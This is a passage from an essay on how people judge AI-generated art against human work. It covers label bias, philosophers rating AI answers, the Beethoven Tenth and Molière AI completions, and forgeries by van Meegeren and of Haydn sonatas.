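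The label seems not to have swayed readers when they could check the text against a rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter *e*, and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. When it carried Queneau's name, only 6 of 33 did. The samples are small, but there is no sign that his name made readers excuse the mistakes.

Readers still form beliefs about the author when the labels are hidden. Chen and colleagues studied an online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human (24 were) or an AI (26 were). The median respondent got 60% correct. Most respondents also named a favourite, and 9,152 of them had judged its source. They called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 points after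 adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human".

The pattern held for all 50 pictures, and was about as strong for AI favourites as for human ones. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did thought a human had made it. AI made 55.6% of the favourites, close to its share of the pictures in the test, so liking a picture was useless as a guide to its source.

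These figures can't show whether people liked pictures because they thought humans had made them, or the reverse. Respondents named their favourite after judging all the sources, so they could have chosen from the pictures they already believed were human. Readers in the poetry experiment rated each poem first. For each extra point they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say afterwards that a human had written it. But they might have guessed the author before rating the poem, so this order doesn't settle the question either.

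Among participants in the poetry experiment who did receive labels, those told that the poems were by named poets rated them 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI had written them. This effect is large, but smaller than the AI poems' lead of 1.12 points among readers without labels. If the two effects add up, accurate labels would reduce that lead to about 0.3 points. In the Queneau experiment, where the lead was already small, accurate labels removed it.

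Bias of this kind could explain part of the reversal in the study of imitations. The trained writers knew what ordinary AI prose was like, and may have recognised the prompted passages and marked them down. Fine-tuning would then have helped by disguising the source as well as by improving the prose. But bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Correct labels lowered GPT-4's result by only 7.5 points in the Queneau experiment, while the prompted models fell more than 20 points short of an even split when trained writers judged them. Disguise would also remove the bias against the fine-tuned models' passages without creating one in their favour, unless the judges mistook the human passages for the machine's, so it can't easily account for those models' 74% on style.

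When judging quality, the trained writers chose the fine-tuned models' text 58% of the time, so a penalty of 7.5 points would remove almost the entire lead. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the preferences would hold if judges were told which texts were AI-generated. They could find out by showing the same pairs to new judges with correct labels, swapped labels and no labels, the method Haverals and Martin used.

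### Philosophers who came to rate AI answers higher

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) had one group of judges rate AI answers over three years, while the models improved. The group, recruited in 2023, consisted of 16 philosophy scholars and students. Every year they proposed questions that they thought would best separate human answers from a machine's. Eleven philosophers with doctorates answered some of the questions, and OpenAI's then-current model answered all of them. The group then rated the answers blind from 1 to 5, using criteria it had designed.

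| Year | Model | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, the AI scored higher on all six criteria. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 to 3.6). It led 4.1 to 3.7 on philosophical depth.

The study is too small for much confidence in the exact figures. Nine of the 16 raters were students at the start, only four were professors, and four people had dropped out by the final year. Each human expert answered one randomly chosen question a year, which may have been outside their specialty. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and describe their analysis as ongoing. The human average also rose by nearly half a point, although the same eleven people were answering, so the raters may have become more generous or the questions easier.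 That would explain some of the AI's rise, but not why it overtook the humans, since the same raters judged both in the same year.

In interviews, the philosophers' opinions moved the other way. Many were dismissive in 2023 but had come to regard AI as a useful assistant by 2024. By 2025, they were arguing that it couldn't really philosophise, because it has no experience of the world and no problems of its own. Some also said that the AI's answers lacked originality, and their own blind ratings count against that claim. The ratings don't refute the stronger claim that AI can't philosophise, because a text can show depth and originality without revealing whether its author understood anything.

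The philosophers had a better chance than the novelists to say what they valued, because they wrote their criteria before seeing the answers. Meng and colleagues suggest that the criteria may still have missed qualities such as the courage to commit to a value or to question a premise. One participant proposed testing for real insight by checking whether an answer challenges the assumptions behind the question. The next set of ratings could include this test, since raters can apply it to an anonymous text. Another held that real philosophy comes with confusion and suffering, but blind raters could not establish from a finished answer whether its author had felt either.

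## Case reports: works completed by scholars and machines

A *completion* is someone else's finished version of a work that its author left incomplete. Whoever makes one has to guess what the author would have written. Musicians have argued over completions for more than two centuries, usually about these guesses. The standards they have worked out also apply to two recent AI projects, a version of Beethoven's Tenth Symphony and the Molière comedy staged at Versailles.

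### Mozart's Requiem

When Mozart died on 5 December 1791, he had finished only the opening movement of his Requiem. He had drafted much of the rest, writing the voice parts, the bass and some hints for the orchestra, but the Lacrimosa broke off after eight bars. His pupil Franz Xaver Süssmayr completed the score in 1792 and later said that he had composed the Sanctus, Benedictus and Agnus Dei entirely himself.

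Critics have long complained about Süssmayr's part-writing and orchestration, and about his Osanna, a short fugue that the choir sings first in D major and later in B flat major. Composers of the period normally kept the same key both times. In the 1960s, a scholar found a sketch by Mozart for a fugue on the word "Amen", on a leaf that also has music for another part of the Requiem. The fugue would fit the end of the Lacrimosa, where Süssmayr set "Amen" to two chords.

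Later editors used this evidence in different ways:

| Editor | Süssmayr's own movements | End of the Lacrimosa |
|---|---|---|
| Franz Beyer, early 1970s | Kept, with changes mainly to the orchestration | Süssmayr's two chords |
| Richard Maunder, 1988 | Sanctus and Benedictus removed, Agnus Dei kept | A fugue built on the sketch |
| Robert Levin, 1990s | Kept but partly rewritten, with both Osannas in D major | A fugue built on the sketch |

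The editors mainly disagree about how much authority Süssmayr has. He was a much weaker composer than Mozart, but he knew Mozart in his last months and may have had spoken instructions or scraps of paper that are now lost. An editor who removes Süssmayr's work may therefore lose some of Mozart's ideas, but the work probably also contains mistakes that Mozart would not have made.

The quality of the best passages in the Agnus Dei does not settle whether Süssmayr wrote them. If we credit every good bar to Mozart, we can never discover that Süssmayr wrote something good. Maunder kept the Agnus Dei because part of it resembles an earlier Mozart mass. That is a better reason, but it is not decisive, since a pupil could have borrowed from the same mass.

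### Mahler's Tenth Symphony

Gustav Mahler drafted all five movements of his Tenth Symphony from beginning to end in the summer of 1910, but he died the next year with most of the orchestration undone and some passages very sparse. The British musicologist Deryck Cooke worked on the draft for the BBC's Mahler centenary in 1960, and an orchestra first played Cooke's full version in 1964.

Cooke called his score of Mahler's Tenth Symphony a "performing version of the draft", not a completion. He accepted that Mahler would have revised the music if he had lived, so he offered listeners the symphony roughly as it stood in 1910. His published score prints Mahler's draft underneath the orchestral parts, so anyone who can read music can see what Cooke added.

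The American Clinton Carpenter took a bolder approach. He thought the draft lacked Mahler's usual counterpoint, so he added new melodies, along with others from Mahler's earlier works because Mahler often quoted himself. Carpenter may well be right that Mahler would have added more lines, but he is much less likely to be right about any particular line. Cooke's version probably has too little in it, but its gaps are easy to see, while a listener can't easily hear which melodies Carpenter added.

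Editors in both disputes try to keep what the author wrote and, where nothing survives, to follow the author's habits and the practice of the time. The more careful ones also show who wrote which notes, and don't claim to have recovered the lost work. Winter (1991), in *Of Realizations, Completions, Restorations and Reconstructions*, complained that people who make completions seldom state their assumptions, and that the results had become media events that threatened to blur the line between scholarship and public relations.

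The amount of surviving material matters to some listeners. *Beethoven 101* (1989) praises Brian Newbould's completions of Schubert but rejects a completion of Beethoven's Tenth, because Newbould had more to work with. In one symphony, Schubert had written at least one line of music in every bar. But general acceptance is a poor guide to how much of a work is authentic. Stereophile (2010) points out that leading conductors had avoided completions of Bruckner's Ninth, although most of these contain far less music by someone else than the usual completions of Mozart's Requiem, Puccini's *Turandot* and Elgar's Third Symphony, which audiences accept. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference.

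### What survives of Beethoven's Tenth

Until the 1980s, many people doubted that Beethoven ever wrote down any of his Tenth Symphony. The musicologist Barry Cooper then identified about 250 bars of sketches for a first movement, none with more than about 30 bars of continuous music. In 1988 he combined them into a slow section in E flat major with a fast one in C minor in the middle. He also found ideas for later movements, but judged them too slight to complete.

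Cooper set out several questions to ask before completing a work: how nearly finished it is, how accurately anyone can guess the rest, whether the composer meant to finish it, how important it is, and how good the surviving material is. Beethoven's Tenth Symphony does well on the last three. Eight days before he died, Beethoven wrote that he intended to finish it. But those three questions give reasons for wanting a completion, and only the first two help judge whether it is likely to be right.

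A little outside evidence supports Cooper's movement. Beethoven is supposed to have played part of the symphony on the piano to his friend Karl Holz, whose description matches the sketches Cooper identified. But the match is not independent confirmation if Cooper used the description to pick out the sketches. *Enigms of Tenth Symphony of Beethoven* finds that Cooper's movement agrees in good part with Beethoven's own references to the work, but even more with ideas from his earlier pieces. We would expect this whether Beethoven was looking back at his youth or Cooper was imitating Beethoven. Winter's article discussed Cooper's version, and Cooper replied in the same journal with *Beethoven's Tenth Symphony* (1992).

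### Training a model to continue the sketches

For Beethoven's 250th anniversary, Deutsche Telekom paid a team to develop the remaining fragments of his Tenth Symphony with AI. *Roll Over, Beethoven* puts the number of sketches at around 200, but most are tiny. Walter Werzowa, the team's composer, says in Carey's *Beethoven’s Unfinished 10th Symphony Brought to Life by Artificial Intelligence* that a movement can have up to 40,000 notes, while some of Beethoven's themes had about 20.

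In the BBC Science Focus interview *How an AI finished Beethoven's last symphony*, Ahmed Elgammal, who led the AI work, says the team trained its first model on composers such as Bach, Haydn and Mozart, as if it were a young musician of the period, and then trained it further on Beethoven. Without guidance, the model's output drifted from its theme after a few notes, so human experts went through many pieces and labelled where each theme appeared and where the composer developed it.

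Gotham, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Beethoven X*, describe separate models for extending a melody, harmonising it, joining two passages and assigning notes to instruments. To train the joining model, they hid a run of consecutive notes in an existing piece and had the model predict them. They used only music that Beethoven wrote or could have known. Human completers have long tended to let in later music and their own style, and they hoped this would help with both problems.

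The team had to make many musical decisions before any model could start. The earliest plan for the symphony, from 1817 or 1818, is in words, and no one can tell which of its ideas were for the Tenth and which for the Ninth. The plan mentions the hymn "Herr Gott dich loben wir", so the team added the hymn's melody to its material as a "pseudo-sketch", although Beethoven had not written it out.

In the sketch for the scherzo, a fast movement, some notes have stems but no clear heads. Gotham and colleagues write that if they had wanted only to copy the ink, they would probably have read one note as an E flat. They chose D, partly because it produces a pattern of rising fourths found elsewhere in the sketches and in a late piano sonata. This is reasonable editing, and they are open about it. But such choices are partly responsible for the scherzo's resemblance to late Beethoven, so that resemblance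 can't also be evidence that they read the sketch correctly.

Every morning, Werzowa received an email with hundreds of variations from the models and listened to them all. He could use as little as a single bar, combine it with others, or ask for more. The team required every note in the finished work to come from the models. Matthew Guzdial, a researcher who was not involved, told Carey that the genius was in the human who did the selecting. The Beethoven Orchestra Bonn premiered the result, a scherzo and a rondo, on 9 October 2021.

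### Listening for the joins

In November 2019, almost two years before the premiere, a pianist in Bonn played some of the AI's extensions of the sketches to journalists, music scholars and Beethoven experts. The team challenged them to say where Beethoven's phrases ended and the AI's began. Elgammal's Smithsonian magazine article, *How Artificial Intelligence Completed Beethoven’s Unfinished Tenth Symphony*, reports that the listeners couldn't. A few days later, a string quartet played one of the pieces at a news conference, and only people who knew the sketches intimately could tell where the AI's music began.

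Those people already knew where the sketches ended. Someone who has memorised a four-bar sketch will notice when the fifth bar arrives, even without any feeling for Beethoven's style, so their success doesn't show that experts can hear the difference. The others' failure doesn't show much either, because Elgammal gives no numbers and finding an exact join is hard. In a 40-bar piece with one join, a listener who could narrow the join down to ten bars would have learned a good deal from the music, but would still name the wrong bar nine times in ten.

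The listeners may also have had very little pure Beethoven to compare with. His sketches for the Tenth are mostly bare melodies, so if the pianist's score had an accompaniment, someone or something else had written it. The audience would then have been trying to hear where the AI took over the melody, in music whose harmony was not Beethoven's from the start.

A better version of the test would use unfamiliar passages from works that Beethoven finished. Some would continue as he wrote them, the AI would continue others, and a human imitator would continue the rest. The imitator could be someone like Robert Levin, who revised Mozart's Requiem and was on the Beethoven team. Listeners would say whether the composer changed partway through each passage. If they reported a change as often in the genuine passages as in the AI's, that would be some evidence that the AI can imitate Beethoven's style.

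Later accounts made the test sound stronger than it was. *How Beethoven Would Rage at the AI That Dares Finish Him Off*, in The Common Reader, says that when the completed Tenth was played, only people who knew the sketches could spot the transition. The team had tested only a couple of minutes of music, long before it completed the symphony. The article concedes that no one could say whether Beethoven would have written it this way.

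### What the critics heard

Covell (2022), in *Mostly Symphonies 41. / (Dis)Arrangements 14*, found no good music in either movement. He thought they sounded less like late Beethoven than like Rossini, Mendelssohn, or a less gifted composer from later in the century. He singled out a timpani flourish in the style of Bruckner, who was two years old when Beethoven died, and an organ part that he thought served no purpose. Lebrecht (2022), in *The thin, grim line between music and necrophilia*, called the opening a student's paraphrase of the Fifth Symphony.

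These critics knew they were listening to AI work, and knowing that lowers people's ratings. The Beethoven biographer Jan Swafford admits that when a magazine asked him for a review, he replied that he already had a good idea of what he would think. In a passage Kleon quotes, Swafford concludes that art has to show us a person struggling and somehow doing the impossible. That objection would apply equally to an AI symphony that matched Beethoven's intentions note for note, so it is not evidence about this one.

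Covell's complaints about style are more useful because other people can check them against the score. If he is right that some passages sound later than Beethoven, the team's precaution of training the models on no later music failed. One possible reason is that Werzowa, who had surely heard plenty of Bruckner and Mendelssohn, chose the passages. The models could also have produced a later style by chance. If the rejected variations sounded no later than Beethoven on average, and the chosen ones did, Werzowa's selection would be the likely cause.

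### A play for 1674

Molière left no draft of *L'Astrologue ou les Faux Présages*, so the play is not strictly a completion. Sorbonne University calls it an impossible play of 1674. The team tried to write it by following Molière's own steps, from his reading to a synopsis and then dialogue.

The project began in 2023. Rick On Theater's *AI & Molière* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* report by Laura Cappelle, describes how early models no longer retained the beginning of the play when generating the later scenes. The director, Mickaël Bouffard, nearly gave up. Newer models handled length better but still dragged out comic metaphors and produced naive jokes. By January 2026 the team had revised the synopsis 15 times.

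The team trained a model from the French company Mistral on Molière's works, other texts of his time and books from his library. But according to Sorbonne University's *Molière Ex Machina*, talking to the model worked better than training it on texts or giving it excerpts to follow. The team proposed situations, explained why a draft failed, suggested devices typical of Molière's comedy and asked for another version. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning did far better than prompting, but they tested short passages, whereas this comedy had to hold together over 18 scenes. Conversation also gave the scholars more chances to do the thinking themselves.

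A member of Obvious, the trio of artists who ran the models, told La Brèche that the text took 20,000 exchanges. A ninety-minute play with music and dancing probably has fewer than 20,000 words, so that would be more than one exchange per spoken word. Reading committees of specialists in literature and linguistics then checked the results.

The team's statements about authorship are hard to reconcile. Its press kit says that no human wrote a word of the play, but credits the text to five people: Bouffard, the doctoral student Coraline Renaux and the three members of Obvious. Sorbonne University's press release says more cautiously that no word came directly from the hand of a *single* human author, which is also true of many jointly written plays. Obvious' *Self Originated Project N.2* describes the synopsis and dialogue as AI-generated, while the university uses the term "co-written".

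Even the strongest of these statements leaves room for a large human contribution. A person can describe a joke to the model, reject forty attempts and accept the one that matches what they had in mind. The model would then have generated every word of a joke it didn't invent. Bouffard does credit the AI with some inventions, including the name of the astrologer, Pseudoramus.

### Who praised the play

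The French press was enthusiastic. *20 Minutes*, quoted in La Brèche, found the imitation striking and almost disconcerting. In The Star's *French scholars seek to resurrect Moliere with AI play*, a reporter from the news agency AFP who attended a rehearsal wrote that the plot and dialogue appeared plausible. SCAI's *When artificial intelligence meets Molière* (2026) also described the premiere warmly, but SCAI is Sorbonne University's own AI centre.

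Lise Michel, a Molière scholar at the University of Lausanne, told Cappelle that she had treated the synopsis as a game, looking for anything that didn't sound quite right. She was one of the project's scientific advisers, so her comments are good evidence of how carefully the team worked, but not an independent judgment of the play. The director and scholar Aurore Evain, who revives forgotten plays by women, called the project a "Tartuffery", after Molière's hypocrite, and attacked its budget of $1.75 million (AFP gives the cost as €1 million). She wrote this before the premiere and was objecting to the project rather than its dialogue.

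Pierre-Marie Chauvin, the vice-president of the university who brought the team together, proposed a simpler test, whether the play makes people laugh. This has the advantage that the audience decides the result, not the scholars. But the first performances were by invitation, mainly for the project's own teams, partners, sponsors, and staff and students of the university. The public performances in Paris that June were a fairer test. Even there, laughter would show that the comedy worked when these actors performed it, not that it resembled Molière. The same company could perform a forgotten comedy from the 1670s to a similar audience and compare the laughs, which would at least separate the effect of the text from that of the acting.

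### When the judges have already edited the work

Both teams relied on experts to choose and correct the AI's output, which was probably the best way to make something good. But it also makes the experts' approval of the result almost worthless as evidence of quality. The Molière team revised until it was satisfied, so it would have approved the final text whether or not it was good. Its approval is still slight evidence, because the team might have given up, as Bouffard nearly did.

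Other scholars would provide a better test, but they would probably share many of the team's beliefs about Molière. If specialists wrongly think that he avoided a certain kind of joke, the advisers might remove every such joke, and outside specialists might then praise the play as authentic. Specialists would also recognise Molière's own scenes in a discrimination test, so researchers would have to mix scenes from *L'Astrologue* with scenes from obscure comedies of the 1670s and ask which ones are modern. That would test how well the play matches the style of the period, but not Molière's own style.

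Selection also makes it very hard to judge how good the model is. Suppose the quality of its drafts follows a bell curve, and an expert hears 200 of them and keeps the best. If the expert judges perfectly, the chosen draft will average about 2.7 standard deviations better than the model's typical work. If the expert's impressions have a correlation of only 0.5 with real quality, the gain is half as large, but the chosen draft still beats about 91% of the others. A listener who hears only the finished symphony can't tell whether it came from a strong model and a poor selector or from a weak model and an excellent selector.

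An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would take drafts from a strong model and a weak one, and from each they would pick some pieces at random and let an expert pick others without knowing the source. New judges would then rate everything blind:

- The difference between the two models' random drafts measures what the better model adds.
- The difference between an expert's choices and random ones measures what the selector adds.

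It would also help to have the expert compose a few pieces unaided. If Werzowa's own imitations of Beethoven were as good as the ones he assembled from the models' output, listeners would have little reason to credit the AI with anything except speed. For the Molière play, selection is only part of the problem, because the scholars also told the model what to write. Researchers would need to have people who know little about Molière prompt the same model and see how much worse the results were.

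### Ruling completions out

Gotham, in *It could be!*, asks whether a completion has one correct answer or a set of equally credible ones. The Tenth has at least three versions: Cooper's, the Telekom team's, and a four-minute AI extract that an orchestra in Lausanne played in 2021, as Inquirer's *Unfinished Beethoven piece reimagined in a click* reports. According to Classical Voice North America's *A.I. vs Human Beethoven in Spokane*, one American orchestra played both Cooper's version and the Telekom team's in one concert for direct comparison. But the two versions complete different movements, and a concert can show only which one the audience prefers.

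Even slight uncertainty about each decision makes the claim that a completion is exactly what the composer would have written almost certainly false. If a completer makes 100 independent choices, with a 90% chance of matching the composer on each, about 90 will match. That would be impressive, but the chance that all 100 match is about 1 in 38,000. Without the original, nobody can tell which choices are wrong. People who restore damaged inscriptions can at least test their methods by hiding letters that survive.

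Some completions can still be ruled out, or nearly so, most clearly when they include things that did not yet exist. Beethoven would not have written for the tuba in 1827, because it was patented in 1835. A word that entered French in the nineteenth century is equally strong evidence against a play meant to date from 1674, although a word may be used in speech long before it appears in a dictionary. Biography can also exclude options. The Molière team trained its music model on Marc-Antoine Charpentier, who wrote the music for Molière's last play. Jean-Baptiste Lully would have been a poor choice because he and Molière had fallen out in 1672.

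Surviving documents can also count against a completion. If the Amen sketch belongs to the Requiem, Süssmayr's two chords are probably not what Mozart had planned. But composers abandon ideas, so a sketch is weaker evidence than it looks. One theme that the team used in its rondo also appears in a minuet that Beethoven finished himself, the *Gratulations-Menuett*. Critics can compare his treatment of the theme with the AI's, provided the minuet was not in the training data. But having used the theme in the minuet, Beethoven might have wanted a different one for the symphony.

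A composer's habits are the least reliable grounds for ruling anything out. None of Beethoven's first eight symphonies has a part for voices, so a scholar judging an anonymous completion of the Ninth in 1820 could have rejected the choral finale as unlike him. Statistically, eight cases without an exception are compatible with a true exception rate as high as about 31%, and we should most expect exceptions in a composer's late works. Similarly, no earlier Beethoven symphony has an organ, as Covell's completion does, but the 1818 plan mentions a church hymn and the old church modes, so an organ can't be ruled out. Anyone who proposes a rule of this kind could first test it on each of the master's finished works and count how many genuine pieces it would exclude.

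The case for astrology as the theme of the Molière play is weaker than it first appears. Rick On Theater notes that Molière's collaborator Jean Donneau de Visé had a comedy about astrology staged after Molière's death, so someone from that circle thought the subject would work. But that comedy responded to the great comet of 1680, which Molière could not have known about in 1674. Chauvin also says that astrology let the team discuss disinformation, which is a good reason to choose it for an audience in 2026 but not one Molière could have had.

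New discoveries would provide the fairest test. Before anyone finds another sketch for Beethoven's Tenth, the makers of each version could write down what they expect it to contain, such as the key of the finale or whether there are voices. If the sketch settled a point on which the versions disagree, it would be evidence for the version it matched, but only on that point. Other points may have no right answer, because Beethoven may never have decided them. In his plan of 1818, he wrote "or" between two ideas three times.

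## Case reports: forgeries that experts accepted

A newly found sketch could settle a dispute between completions only if it was genuine. Forgers produce false discoveries, and they work much as the Beethoven team did, by studying the master's known work and adding to it. Experts then judge a work they have no record of, without knowing they are being tested. If the truth comes out later, we learn whether they were right. Unlike the listeners in most online tests, these experts could take as long as they liked, and they had reputations to lose.

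### The Supper at Emmaus

In 1937, a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family estate showed the art historian Abraham Bredius a large painting of Christ at supper with his disciples at Emmaus. Bredius was in his eighties and had spent much of his life studying Johannes Vermeer. According to ArtBabble's *Van Meegeren's Fake Vermeers*, he had already discovered two Vermeers, one of which had been on sale under another painter's name. A novice might reasonably trust someone with that track record.

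Bredius announced the painting in the *Burlington Magazine* as Vermeer's masterpiece, "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". The website Essential Vermeer quotes him praising the signature, the dots of paint on the bread, the untouched canvas and a depth of religious feeling that he found in no other Vermeer. Time's *Art*, a contemporary report, pointed to the lemon yellow and pearl grey, and to a wine jug, a girl and a young man who also appear in well-known Vermeers. Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen in Rotterdam bought the painting as an extraordinary Vermeer, according to the museum's *The men at Emmaus*.

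The painter was Han van Meegeren, a Dutch artist who resented critics for neglecting his work. He had spent four years learning to make new paint look old. Oil paint normally takes about 50 years to harden fully, so he mixed his pigments with Bakelite, a synthetic resin, and baked the canvas. He painted over a real seventeenth-century picture after removing most of the original paint but keeping the cracks.

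Van Meegeren also chose his subject cleverly. He had first tried the domestic interiors for which Vermeer is famous, but anyone could compare those with the interiors in museums. Scholars, including Bredius, suspected that Italian painting had influenced the young Vermeer, so van Meegeren based a biblical scene on a composition by Caravaggio. The picture seemed to confirm their theory, and they could attribute whatever looked unlike Vermeer to Italian influence. The familiar jug and faces were weak evidence that Vermeer painted it, because a forger can copy them from the known paintings.

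In May 1945, the authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. He replied that he had painted it himself, along with the *Emmaus* and several others. The confession alone was poor evidence, because collaboration carried the death penalty, while forgery, by his account, carried at most two years in prison. He then painted another "Vermeer" under guard, which proved he could make such a picture but not that he had made the ones already sold. The Bakelite is better evidence on that point, because nobody could have used it before the twentieth century.

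Today the *Emmaus* strikes many people as clumsy and obviously modern. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, compares the deep-set, hollowed eyes to those in photographs of 1930s celebrities, and describes the limp hands and inconsistent light that critics now see in van Meegeren's fakes. She argues that the features typical of the 1930s helped the forgeries at the time, because experts valued these features without noticing that they were modern. Bredius ranked an imitation above the exemplars, which was in effect a superiority claim, and the qualities he admired most may well have been van Meegeren's own.

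### Six lost sonatas

Joseph Haydn kept a draft catalogue of the opening bars of his works, partly to protect himself from publishers who sold other people's music under his name. It lists seven keyboard sonatas, probably from the late 1760s, that nobody has found. Early in 1993 Winfried Michel, a flautist and composer from Münster, sent the pianist and scholar Paul Badura-Skoda photocopies of what appeared to be an old manuscript of six of them. Michel said the manuscript belonged to an elderly local woman. Badura-Skoda recorded the sonatas, and his wife Eva, a musicologist, sent the recordings and copies to the Haydn scholar H. C. Robbins Landon. Landon announced the discovery in London on 14 December.

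Reece's *Composing Authority in Six Forged "Haydn" Sonatas* (2018) shows how well the music suited its judges' theories. Landon had written years earlier that the lost minor-key sonatas must have resembled Haydn's stormy C minor sonata of about 1771, and the forgeries sounded to him just as he had predicted. Eva Badura-Skoda believed that fortepianos, which can play both loudly and softly, were readily available in Vienna from the 1760s, and the forgeries' wide range of dynamics fit that belief.

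Paul Badura-Skoda felt sure Haydn had written the sonatas because the music was so original and took so many unexpected turns. But unexpected turns are evidence for Haydn only if he was more likely than an imitator to write them, and a forger who knows that scholars expect surprises will provide some. Each sonata also began with the bars listed for it in Haydn's catalogue, which anyone could have looked up.

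The Joseph Haydn Institute in Cologne had rejected the manuscript four days before Landon's press conference. Its experts noticed modern quotation marks and a forward slash. The writing seemed to come from a steel-nibbed pen, but such pens became common only decades after 1805, the approximate date suggested by a supposed tracing of the watermark. Stephen Roe of Sotheby's saw that the copyist drew rests in a form that became common in manuscripts only after twentieth-century changes in music printing. He also noticed that a German library shelf mark was in the same handwriting as the music and its Italian title, although a librarian would normally have added the shelf mark.

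Deseret News' *6 Lost Sonatas by Haydn May Be Forgeries, Experts Say* reports another doubt, from the Harvard musicologist Christoph Wolff. Haydn had not listed the six sonatas as a set or even consecutively, so Wolff found it odd that they turned up together in one manuscript. Michel refused to name the owner, and no original ever appeared. The handwriting also matched a published facsimile of a sonata by "Giovanni Paolo Simonetti", a Baroque composer whom Michel had invented.

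It is harder to say whether the style alone could have exposed the sonatas. The musicologist Michael Beckerman wrote in 1994 that no musician or scholar would say for sure, from the score alone, whether they were Haydn's. James Webster, a Haydn specialist, replied that he thought poorly of the music, and quoted the institute's complaints about technical faults and inconsistent form. The institute's experts had examined the music and the manuscript together, so nobody knows whether the stylistic faults would have convinced them without the suspicious handwriting. Beckerman was also asking for certainty, which is a high standard, since a scholar can have good grounds for doubting an attribution without being certain.

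One chord in the D minor sonata is unusual for the 1760s but not impossible. It works in a way that theorists usually associate with much later music, but Reece finds a comparable chord in Mozart's overture to *Idomeneo*, written about a decade after the supposed date of the sonata. Admirers of Haydn could take the chord as a sign of genius.

Michel also left a two-page gap in one sonata and supplied his own completion. Badura-Skoda accepted the music around the gap as Haydn's, but he found Michel's completion unconvincing and preferred the one he wrote himself. He may have been right about the completion, and not responding only to the names, since it brings the main theme back in an unexpected key, which Haydn rarely did. Reece suggests that Michel may have written it badly on purpose to hide his skill.

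### Physical evidence and stylistic judgement

| Evidence | *Supper at Emmaus* | "Haydn" sonatas |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Bakelite in the paint | Signs of a steel-nibbed pen |
| Provenance | A false story about a family estate | An unnamed owner and no original manuscript |
| Handwriting | No help, since Bredius admired the signature | Modern punctuation, the shelf mark and a match with Michel's "Simonetti" |
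| Confession | In 1945, under threat of a death sentence | In 2015, Michel told Reece that he had "completed" the sonatas |
| Stylistic judgement | Bredius and most colleagues accepted it | Landon and the Badura-Skodas accepted them, but the institute objected |

Michel's word "completed" matters because the same notes would have been an honest pastiche under his own name. He would not tell Reece how much original material he had. In any case, he would have had no reason to invent a shelf mark if he had been completing a work openly.

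Physical and documentary evidence was more reliable than style in both cases, partly because it is harder to explain away. A steel nib, for example, could not be explained as a sign of Haydn's originality. But a new chorale or short story from a language model usually reaches its judges as a computer file, with no paint or ink to examine. The best equivalent would be a reliable record of who generated it, with which model and when. Without one, judges would have to rely mostly on style, which misled Bredius and Landon.

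After the forgeries were exposed, critics turned against the *Emmaus*, but Landon still thought highly of the sonatas. He told The Independent that if they were a fraud, somebody should bring the forger to London to produce more. His position is consistent, since music can be good whoever wrote it. But he formed his opinion when he thought the music was Haydn's, and he had a reputation to defend, so his praise is weak evidence of how the sonatas would do in a blind comparison.

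### Goodman on perfect fakes

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman imagines looking at an original painting and a copy that he can't tell apart. He knows from laboratory tests which is which. He asks whether there is any aesthetic difference between them for him now, and answers that there is. Allesøe (2018), in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, sets out his three reasons:

1. Knowing that one picture is a forgery is evidence of a difference that he may learn to see.
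2. This knowledge makes his present looking a form of training.
3. It changes what he looks for, and so changes his experience of the two pictures already.

Goodman uses van Meegeren to show how such learning happens. Experts judge an unfamiliar picture by comparing it with those they already accept, which he calls the *precedent class*. Each fake they accept makes the next one look more normal. Vermeer's only undisputed biblical scene is *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*, and van Meegeren sold six biblical "Vermeers". An expert judging the sixth against the other biblical scenes would have compared it with five fakes and one genuine picture. After van Meegeren confessed, experts could remove the fakes from the class and use them to learn what a van Meegeren looks like.

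The set of paintings accepted as Vermeers was unreliable even before the *Emmaus*. Essential Vermeer notes that a 1935 exhibition in Rotterdam showed fifteen paintings as Vermeers, six of which were not his. The scholar A. B. de Vries listed 43 Vermeers in 1939 but only 35 in 1948. Van Meegeren had sold at most two "Vermeers" by the time of the first list, so most of the eight that de Vries dropped must have been other doubtful works that the scandal made him reconsider.

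Goodman says that any knowledgeable layman can now easily tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer. This is plausible, but most people who look at the *Emmaus* today already know it's a fake. A fairer test would be to teach students about Vermeer from genuine works alone, then show them the *Emmaus* among unfamiliar pictures of the period. If they rejected it, removing the fakes from the precedent class would be enough to explain why laymen can now tell the difference. If they accepted it, people probably need to study known van Meegerens as well to tell them apart from Vermeers.

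The main objection to Goodman is that a copy might be so perfect that nobody could ever learn to tell it from the original. Looking at the two now could not then train anyone to see a difference later. Goodman replies that nobody can establish by looking that a copy is this perfect, because somebody may always notice a difference in the future. A sceptic who says that only visible differences matter would therefore need some other kind of proof.

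This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is relevant when the copy is perfect. As *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* points out, a comedian can make us hear English words in an Italian aria, and we learn nothing about the aria. Goodman can say that the new way of looking leads to real discoveries with an ordinary fake, but it never would with a perfect one.

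AI imitations mostly avoid this problem. A new chorale differs in its notes from every chorale Bach wrote, so there is always something a judge might learn to notice. Goodman's argument doesn't imply that this difference will make the AI's work worse, since he explicitly declines to argue that forgeries are worse than originals.

### How quickly a discrimination test dates

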